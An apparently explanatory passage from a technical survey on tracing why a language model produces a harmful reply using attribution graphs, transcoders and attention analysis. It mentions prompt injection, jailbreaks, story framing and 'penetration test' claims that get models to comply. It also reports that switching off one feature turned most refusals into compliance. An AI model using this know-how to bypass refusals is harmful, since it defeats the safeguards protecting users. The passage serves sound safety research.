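An attention layer contains many parallel heads, each with two parts. The QK circuit (query and key) sets how much the head draws on each position. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including that one. The dot product of the query and a key is an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The OV circuit (output and value) determines what the head copies from each position, and the head scales each copy by that position's weight.

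The local replacement model treats attention weights as constants, so its edges include the OV circuit but not the QK circuit. A word that matters mainly because it directs attention to another word may therefore seem unimportant in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happened to "National" in their acronym prompt, which had minimal influence on the output in their graph.

The simplest example from Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, edges run directly from features on the first "Sally" to the output. These edges correctly show that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but they don't show how it found the word that had followed "Aunt" the first time, a behaviour called induction. Older methods could explain induction in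 very small models, so Ameisen and colleagues describe this case as a kind of regression.

Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They report many prompts on which frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

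Suppose a user pastes in a long document that contains a hidden instruction, and the model obeys it and produces a harmful reply. The graph may correctly trace the reply to that instruction without showing why the model attended to the instruction and not to the system prompt forbidding such a reply.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include this missing step. For a query position q and a key position k, a head's attention score is

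score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x is the residual stream and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The stream at each position is roughly a sum of features, each with an activity a and a direction v. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σ a(i) a(j) × v(i)ᵀ W v(j), plus terms for biases and errors

The sum runs over every pair of a feature i at the query position and a feature j at the key position. In a hypothetical example, a head gives "1945" a score of 5, and 3 of that comes from pairing a "multiple-choice question" feature at the query with a "correct answer" feature at the key. An analyst can rank the pairs by their contribution and examine the largest. But if 200 features are active at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs.

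The analyst also has to know which heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can pass through several attention layers, and at each layer it can go through any head or skip the layer. With ten layers of 32 heads each, there are 33¹⁰ possible routes, or about 1.5 quadrillion. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, so they could calculate how much each head contributed to it.

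In the "Sally" example, some heads first copy information about "Aunt" to the name that follows it. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of selected heads (about 3 to 10 percent of all heads). The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

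For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tended to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option. But error nodes hid many of the inputs to those features, so it is unclear how the model identified 1945 as correct.

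Sometimes the attention heads that carry an edge matter more than the features it connects. The model used similar features at the word "banana" when asked if a banana is yellow and when asked if it is red. One set of heads carried this information if the colour matched, and a different set if it did not. An ordinary attribution graph adds all the heads together, so it does not show this difference.

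This method uses sparse autoencoders, which do not replace the MLP layers, so attributions through those layers are no longer linear and may apply only to very similar inputs. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that keep the transcoders or a similar component, but reconstruction errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the results.

The method also explains attention scores, but the attention weights depend on how the scores at different positions compare. If a head scores only two words, a harmless one at 3 and a dangerous one at 1, their weights are 88 and 12 percent. If the harmless word's score drops to 1, the dangerous word's weight rises to 50 percent, although its own score has not changed. To explain why a model gave a dangerous word little attention, an analyst therefore has to examine the scores of the words that drew attention away from it. Kamath and colleagues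 can calculate the negative contributions to each score but still have to find the important ones by hand.

Labels for attention heads may also be unreliable. A head can behave quite differently on a specific dataset than on text in general, according to the description of HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. So a head that finds correct answers in a quiz may have another role in a harmful conversation.

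### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach is to train an interpretable replacement for attention layers, as transcoders are for MLP layers. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an early attempt at Anthropic to train a wide, simple attention layer to imitate the original. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the training problems. It had more success with multitoken transcoders, whose features move information between positions using combinations of the original heads. Because these features reuse the original attention patterns, they cannot explain those patterns.

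When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single attention head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that a single attention behaviour is often spread over several heads, as a concept can be spread over several neurons, so studying heads one at a time can mislead.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained Lorsa, a full replacement for attention layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Lorsa replaces the 32 attention heads in each layer with about 32,000 heads, of which 128 are active on any token. Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, which makes its effect easier to interpret. In automated tests on a smaller model, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features.

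Lorsa has eight times as many parameters per layer as the attention it replaces, and most of its heads are inactive. A later paper, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), sharply reduced the number of unused parameters and improved reconstruction by starting training from the original heads. A more important limit for explaining attention is that He and colleagues, to save parameters, made Lorsa heads share query and key weights in groups of 128. The 32,000 heads in a Llama layer therefore have only 256 distinct attention patterns, so Lorsa gives much more detail about what information attention moves than about why it moves it.

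The attention graphs that Neuronpedia added in 2026 combine Lorsa with transcoders. According to Lin and colleagues, selecting a Lorsa node shows the features, and pairs of features, that contributed most to its attention. Outsiders can now trace this missing step, but so far only in Qwen3-1.7B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a second method, which finds small, interpretable parts of the query and key vectors and attributes attention scores to them. This method has worked on two kinds of task in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

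A model can also be retrained to make its attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, on ten pruned graphs, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs were needed to account for 90 percent of each edge in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2. This could help a developer who retrains a model before releasing it. Retraining after an incident would not explain the harmful text, because the retrained network is not the one that wrote it.

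### Why silent features can matter

After a harmful reply, investigators often want to know why the model did not refuse. Part of the reason may be that a refusal feature was inactive, and the graph does not show inactive features.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, distinguish two reasons for silence. Either nothing in the prompt drives the feature, or something does but other active features suppress it. Suppose a refusal feature has a threshold of 2:

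| Prompt | Positive input | Negative input | Total | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 7 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmful reply, feature not driven | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful reply, feature suppressed | 7 | −6 | 1 | 0 |

The feature is missing from the graph in both harmful cases, but for different reasons. In the second row, the model may not have detected that the request was harmful. In the third, it detected the same evidence of harm as in the refused request, but something else in the prompt cancelled the effect.

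Swain and Dutta compared refused and answered versions of the same harmful requests in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the answered versions, features that support refusal received more inhibition and were less active. When they switched off the most influential feature on requests that the models had refused, 82.5 percent of the refusals turned into compliance. This suggests that some refusals depend heavily on one feature, but it does not show that reactivating a suppressed feature would restore a refusal. Their measure of inhibition averages activity over the whole prompt and leaves out attention, so it only roughly indicates what suppressed a feature at a particular token.

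### The known-entity circuit

The best-documented case of a suppressed refusal concerns refusals for lack of knowledge rather than refusals of harmful requests. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that fire on almost any chat prompt activate this group, so it appears to be on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it.

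Asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive. A normal graph of "Basketball" shows why the model chose that sport but not why it didn't decline to answer. To find that out, Lindsey and colleagues had to take the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt and trace their inputs on the Jordan prompt.

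Lindsey and colleagues then tested the circuit by activating and suppressing its features. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and once chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, and interesting effects generally required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

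The same circuit helps explain why the model, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a well-known one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

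A model's refusal of harmful requests may be on by default, or it may start only when the model detects harm. If the model complied with a harmful request, something must have switched the refusal off in the first case, while in the second the refusal may never have started. An investigator has to find out which happened.

### Comparing the harmful reply with a refusal

Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts, as in the Batkin and Jordan case. For a harmful reply, the first step is to change the original prompt as little as possible to get a version that the model refuses. The system prompt and chat markers should stay the same. Because sampling is random, the analyst should generate many replies to both versions and confirm that the model usually refuses the new version but not the original.

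The next step is to choose comparable positions. The last position before the reply is usually best, because both prompts end with the same chat marker. A later target token is harder to compare. If the harmful token is the fiftieth in the reply, both prompts must be followed by the same 49 reply tokens, and the model may no longer refuse after a compliant opening.

The analyst then draws both graphs and lists every feature active in either one. The model may have failed to refuse because features active only in the refused version were missing, or because features active only in the harmful case suppressed the refusal. Some differences will reflect only wording, so it helps to repeat the comparison with several pairs of prompts and keep the features that differ consistently.

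The analyst then adds the candidate features to the graph of the harmful reply, even though they were inactive there. This works because a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input whether or not that input crosses the feature's threshold. Comparing the positive and negative edges in the two graphs shows whether the feature received less positive input or more inhibition in the harmful reply. If much of the difference comes from error nodes, the cause remains unknown.

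The edges can also show when attention was responsible. The connection between the same two features can change in strength from one prompt to another only if the attention patterns or the scaling factors change. Suppose a feature for malware has an activity of 4 in both prompts, but its edge to a refusal feature is 6 in the refused version and 0.5 in the harmful one. The model represented malware equally strongly both times, but much less of that information reached the refusal feature in the harmful version. Most likely the model attended elsewhere, and finding out why requires one of the methods for tracing attention. Attention patterns and inactive features can both affect the same reply, as they did in a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues studied.

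Finally, the analyst should test the explanation on the deployed model. They can activate the missing features on the harmful prompt at the level they had in the version the model refused, or weaken the features that suppressed them, and see whether the model now refuses. As a control, they can change unrelated features by the same amount. They should also report whether attention patterns could change during the test, since that can affect the result.

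### What the comparison prompt presupposes

Comparing two prompts explains why the model gave one reply and not another, so the explanation depends on the second prompt. For example, a model might answer a dangerous chemistry question set inside a story. If the second prompt asks the same question without the story, the differences will mostly involve features for fiction. If it keeps the story but names a more notorious chemical, the differences will mostly involve features for recognising danger. Both comparisons may be accurate, but the first shows how the story weakened the refusal, and the second shows why this chemical did not trigger one.

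A poorly matched prompt can make the comparison meaningless. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared 30 attempted attacks on a Llama 2 chat model with ordinary questions, often on different topics. They counted the features that were weaker under attack and found no relation between this count and whether the attack succeeded. Only four attacks succeeded, so any pattern would be hard to detect. The model was also supposed to answer the ordinary questions, so they probably produced little refusal activity that an attack could weaken. Finding missing refusal features requires a comparison prompt that the model refuses.

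The comparison prompt should produce a refusal for the right reason. A model may refuse because it lacks information or because a request is dangerous, and the two kinds of refusal may involve different features. The method also assumes that the transcoder has features for whatever caused the refusal. Otherwise, the cause will be missing from both graphs. If the model complies with every version of the request, there is no refusal to compare with.

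An analyst who chooses a pair must also decide in advance what might have been missing, but can explore an ordinary graph without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest instead switching off active features and seeing which inactive ones become active. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this could take thousands of runs even on a short prompt. The search would also miss features with more than one strong suppressor. For example, if a refusal feature has a threshold of 2, a positive input of 7 and two suppressors that each subtract 6, removing either suppressor raises its total only to 1, so the feature stays inactive.

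## Checking whether the replacement model computes the output the same way

Even a graph that included attention and inactive features would describe the replacement model, which may reach the deployed model's output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the steps match. They point out that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the deployed model, in which case it would have large errors on other kinds of text.

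This matters most when someone uses a graph to predict how the model will respond to other prompts. Suppose a model wrote malware for a user who mentioned a "penetration test". One graph shows the phrase directly activating features for complying, while another shows it activating a feature for authorised security work, which then activates those features. Both graphs explain this reply equally well. But if the second is right, "I have written permission from the owner" may also get the model to comply, and a fix aimed at the original phrase won't prevent that.

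Matching the original model's output on one prompt is only weak evidence that the replacement model computes it the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can agree with the full model on a single input and still be a very different function on all other inputs.

### How a transcoder can memorise what the model computes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very small example of a surrogate with the wrong mechanism. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

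|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A faithful transcoder needs two features for each number in the list, one for positive values and one for negative. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features.

He then repeated one input many times in the training data, the list p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature:

output = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

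Here λ and b are constants, and p·x is the dot product of p with the input. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activity on the repeated input is 3 − 2 = 1, and it outputs p, the correct answer. If only two of the three ones are present, its activity is 0. Nothing in the original network corresponds to this feature, because the network handles each number separately.

The sparsity penalty explains why the memorised feature appeared, because handling p the normal way takes three active features and the memorised feature handles it alone. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often the input was repeated multiplied by how strongly training penalised activity. When 5 percent of the data was repeated, the memorised feature appeared and the ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they stayed inactive on p.

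Real training text also contains repeated passages, including licences and probably stock refusals. If a transcoder memorised a stock refusal as a unit, a graph could show one feature where the deployed model combines several signals.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The memorised feature gives the right answer for p but reacts wrongly to small changes in p. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The memorised feature's activity falls to 0.9, so the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

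The Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. For the first three numbers, the original network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. For the memorised feature, all nine entries are 1, so a graph made from that feature would trace every output to all three inputs.

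Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the difference between the two tables to the training loss:

L(Jacobian) = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. For a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, so calculating the sum in full would take a lot of compute. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results, which takes much less compute and gives the same answer on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, matching the Jacobians this way removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted.

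A transcoder can also satisfy the new loss without becoming more faithful. It can add barely active features with large weights. These features change the slopes a lot but only slightly increase a penalty proportional to activity. The tanh penalty discourages this because it comes closer to counting active features.

Matching the layer's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, the Jacobian includes slopes for those other concepts even when they are absent. A transcoder that matched those slopes would reproduce interference. Olah calls the note very preliminary and advises low confidence in its claims. Its argument concerns a single layer, so it applies more directly to PLTs than to CLTs, whose features can bypass the layer that did the computation.

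### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A PLT must predict each layer's output from that layer's own input, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the original model's. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step. A CLT must also match every layer's output, but it can use features from earlier layers to do so.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem with a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know exactly how the network works. Its first layer has four neurons:

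e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both XORs are true:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

PLTs and a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs both reconstructed the two layers perfectly. The second-layer PLT used the results of the first layer, as the real neuron does. The CLT's eight active features were all in the first layer and acted as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the inputs that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false.

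An attribution graph made from this CLT would have no error nodes and a replacement score of 1, yet it would show one step where the network takes two.

The sparsity penalty is again the likely cause. It depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a value of 1 inside the tanh function, which gives a penalty of 0.76. If it writes to four layers with equally long vectors, the combined length only doubles, because √4 = 2, and the penalty rises to 0.96. Four separate features, one in each layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05. Once an early feature is active, using it to produce the outputs of later layers as well therefore adds little to the penalty.

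The researchers suggest measuring the length of each decoder vector separately and adding the lengths up, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty. Someone who had tried this with CLTs for Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh function may be the reason, since in the example above its input would rise to 4 but the penalty would still be just under 1. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

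### When a missing step leads to wrong predictions

When the researchers first presented this result, one reader replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about other inputs, and asked for an example. A hand-made version of the shortcut provides one. It computes the final answer in a single step, using four features of the form ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each input that makes the expression true. The shortcut matches the two-step network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. But if a and b are 0, c is 1.5 and d is −1.5, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

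Ordinary tests could easily miss this difference. An intervention would reveal it sooner, because silencing e can change the network's answer but has no effect on the shortcut. The researchers also argue that two circuits can be different even if they agree on every input, just as two methods of multiplying numbers can. A missing step is a further problem for investigators, who won't think to test or modify a step that the graph doesn't show.

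A more serious limitation is that the example is so small. Memorising 16 inputs is easy, but memorising a similar network with ten XOR pairs would take a lookup table with 1,024 entries for the true cases alone, while the two-step method would need only 21 neurons. A CLT with millions of features could memorise many common phrases, but not every combination of ideas a user might put in a request. Shortcuts may therefore be more of a problem for stock phrases than for unusual prompts.

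### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If the same thing happens in language models, CLTs should rely more on early layers than PLTs do. The researchers trained both on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and the same training text. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers trained them jointly to keep the comparison fair.

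Existing transcoders produced different attribution graphs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), all layers contributed about equally to the most likely output token, but with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all the contributions came from features in the first two layers.

These results fit the prediction, but they don't prove that the CLT skipped real steps. A CLT is supposed to favour early layers, because it represents a concept once, where the concept first appears, even if the network repeats it in every later layer. This merging also makes the paths in CLT graphs shorter and easier to read.

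The Copenhagen example shows how hard it can be to tell helpful merging from a missing step. The chain of Copenhagen features in the PLT graph looks like simple repetition, but Ameisen and colleagues found that Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the deployed model does work this way, the CLT leaves out part of the mechanism along with the repetition.

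Blocking the signal between the two layers in the deployed model can test whether the later layers only repeat the concept or transform it into something new. The behaviour should survive the block if they only repeat the concept, and break down if they transform it.

The choice of replacement model can also change the overall explanation. Gemma 2 completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the PLT graph, features for words related to selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also respond to other lists of verbs. Weakening them makes the model predict "selling" instead, and has a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, where the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, as if the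 model had memorised the whole passage.

The intervention supports the PLT graph, at least on the role of the verb features. However, the CLT may just lack features for this concept, which wouldn't indicate a general bias. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may have memorised the passage and that the PLTs may have added steps that don't exist. For a harmful reply, the difference could affect the remedy. Removing a dangerous document from the training data may help if the model was reciting it, but probably not if the model worked out the answer from general knowledge.

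### Features that match the network's own neurons

Language models have no known correct circuit, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the neurons they replace. They counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. They treated each neuron as two units because, in the models they studied, a neuron responds to one direction when strongly positive and to another when strongly negative.

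Neuron features are more common in larger models. Two thirds of the way through the network, they account for 58 percent of feature activity in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 83 percent in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 40 percent of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers, with one exception at about 38 percent. In the first third, they make up at most 33 percent.

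The comparison then uses Jacobians, as Olah suggested. At layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in late layers of the other Gemma 3 transcoders they examined. This suggests that the other features reproduce the layer's output but don't respond to small changes in the input the way the layer does. However, the test covers only very small changes, and Olah's point about interference is a reason not to expect a value near 1.

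A second test is to retrain the transcoder with a different random seed and check whether the same features reappear, as they should if they reflect something in the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer and counted how many features had a close match in the other run. TopK transcoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token, while JumpReLU transcoders, like Anthropic's CLTs, keep the features that score above a threshold.

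| Transcoder | Total features | Reappear with another seed | Match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK | 262,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the smallest TopK transcoder, over three quarters of the features that reappeared were neuron features. Making the transcoder about 30 times as large only roughly doubled the number of features that reappeared. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units counting each sign separately, so even with a million features, about as many reappeared as the layer already had units.

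In the JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, at least 54,000 features reappeared without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. Neuron features made up no more than a fifth of this transcoder's reliable features, compared with slightly under half in the TopK transcoder with a million features and most in the two smaller TopK transcoders in the table. A feature that doesn't match a neuron may still be real, and its stability across seeds is worth checking separately.

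Many sparse autoencoder features also depend on the training seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that in one case only 30 percent of 131,000 features reappeared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually, but groups of them can cover the same small set of directions in every run, even though each run divides those directions differently among features. Someone comparing two graphs should therefore look for matching groups as well as matching features.

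Shabalin and Piotrowski's own case studies are a reason to be cautious about dismissing features that match no neuron. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 respond, but each also responds to unrelated things. Two transcoder features at that layer respond only to "red", and each is roughly a combination of four neurons. Here the transcoder seems to have isolated a concept that no single neuron represents.

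Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B is less clear. They identified 87 transcoder features that write to the part of the stream used for addition. Removing all of them reduced accuracy from 94 to 31 percent, while removing only the 63 that closely match neurons reduced it to 75 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard these as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone, which suggests that each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

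They also looked briefly at two open CLTs and found that the features that write most to later layers tend to be the least similar to neurons. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may be unfaithful. However, a feature that correctly merges the work of several layers probably would not match a single neuron either.

### Using neurons as the surrogate

If many transcoder features are copies of neurons, an analyst could use the neurons directly. The simplest way is to keep only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. On its own, this reproduces the network's output badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. For Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

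Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a small correction, a linear map applied to the output of the remaining neurons. This reduced the KL divergence from the original model to below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained much higher. The result held across the models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

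The comparison may favour the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while developers usually train transcoders only to reconstruct each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues showed that transcoders trained on the final output can learn to compensate for one another's errors, and these corrections might do the same. So a lower KL divergence is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the Jacobian result is.

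Graphs made from neurons need no transcoder. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated neurons because they measured MLP outputs, where the contributions of individual neurons have already been mixed. Measuring the neurons' activity before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. They estimate each neuron's influence by multiplying its activity by the slope of the output with respect to that activity, calculated in a copy of the network with its nonlinear parts frozen. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error, but the slopes apply only to the prompt being studied and leave out how the attention patterns formed.

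Arora and colleagues used this method to repeat the Dallas study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Finding the same two-step route in another model and with another kind of unit is good evidence that the route is not an artifact of transcoders. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they picked the 23 neurons, so the close match between the diagrams is weaker evidence than it seems.

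Shabalin and Piotrowski cite *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) as showing that neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. In their own tests, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when highly active, but much harder to interpret across their full range of activity. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of transcoders, though not lower than graphs from TopK transcoders.

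Neuron graphs have also helped to explain an unwanted behaviour in the chat model Gemma 3 27B, which sometimes writes distressed, apologetic replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph to find 41 neurons connected with these replies. Changing the neurons' weights reduced the share of conversations with strongly distressed replies from 66 to 31 percent, while scores on two general tests stayed the same.

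### Rebuilding the graph with a second surrogate

No score shows whether a surrogate is faithful, so an investigator should rebuild the graph with a different surrogate and see which claims still hold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that circuits filed as evidence do not hold up under reasonable changes in the analysis. The circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable, so they differed in more than presentation.

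The choice of second surrogate determines which mistakes the check can reveal.

| Second surrogate, if the first is a CLT | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it may share |
|---|---|---|
| CLT with another seed | features that vary between training runs | skipped steps, memorised text |
| PLTs | skipped steps | memorised text, missing concepts |
| Neurons | memorised text, other artefacts of transcoder training | errors from frozen attention |

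Neurons are usually the easiest option because they require no training and exist in every model. They are least suitable for narrow concepts in early layers, where transcoder features did better in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests. If the first graph came from PLTs, a CLT is still useful for finding chains that may be mere repetition.

Before building the second graph, the investigator should write down the claims to check in terms that don't depend on particular features. Another surrogate can be used to test a claim like "the mention of a penetration test activated a representation of authorised work", but not one like "feature 4,107 activates feature 9,322". The investigator should keep the prompt, target token and contrast token the same. The pruning thresholds may need to differ, so a claim should count as missing only if it is also absent from the unpruned graph.

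The next step is to find the features or neurons in the second graph that play the role described in each claim. Besides having matching labels, they should respond to the same passages as the group in the first graph and make similar signed contributions to the difference between the target and contrast logits. If error nodes supply most of the input at that point in the second graph, the check is inconclusive.

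In the malware example, suppose the CLT graph shows a direct route from "penetration test" to complying, while the PLT and neuron graphs both include a middle step representing authorised security work. All three graphs support the claim that the phrase contributed to the reply. Only two support the middle step, but the CLT's known bias could explain why its graph omits the step. An incident report could state the first claim with some confidence and present the middle step as a hypothesis to test on the deployed model.

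Two graphs that disagree may both be right, because a network may have several circuits that can do the same job. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every possible explanation to be listed, and found many that fitted equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but left open whether this also applies to circuits made of features.

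*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this also holds for harmful replies, a second replacement model is most useful for a token that the model was unlikely to write, because the first graph may show only one of several possible explanations.

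## Testing the graph's claims on the deployed model

Two replacement models can share a mistake, so agreement between their graphs does not establish what the deployed model did. An analyst can test a graph more directly by intervening on the deployed model. If, according to a graph, feature A activates feature B and B raises the logit of token X, the analyst can suppress A and check whether B weakens and X becomes less likely.

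*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features in such a test still belong to the transcoder. The analyst, however, measures the effect on the deployed model's output, so a successful test shows that a direction in that model's activity affects its output, but not that the direction functions as a unit in the model.

The intervention should change only the chosen features. The cleanest way is to start from the true MLP output and add or subtract only those features' contributions, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. Some methods instead encode the model's activity into features, edit one and decode the result, which discards the error. On a prompt with large errors, that loss alone could change the reply. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this second method with a sparse autoencoder,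 and accounts for the lost error by comparing each edit with a run that encodes and decodes without editing.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Suppressing a PLT feature is simple because it writes to only one layer. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so subtracting its contribution at each one as the model runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose layer 2 of the deployed model writes 1 unit of a "Texas" signal, and layer 3 reads that signal and writes 1 more. A CLT may represent both with one early feature that writes 1 unit to each layer. To remove the feature, an analyst subtracts 1 at each layer. But the subtraction at layer 2 leaves layer 3 with no signal to read, so layer 3 already writes nothing when the analyst subtracts 1 there. The total falls from 2 to −1 instead of 0.

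Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record its MLP outputs. They then choose a range of layers and calculate a new output for each layer ℓ in the range:

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (a′ − a) × d(ℓ)

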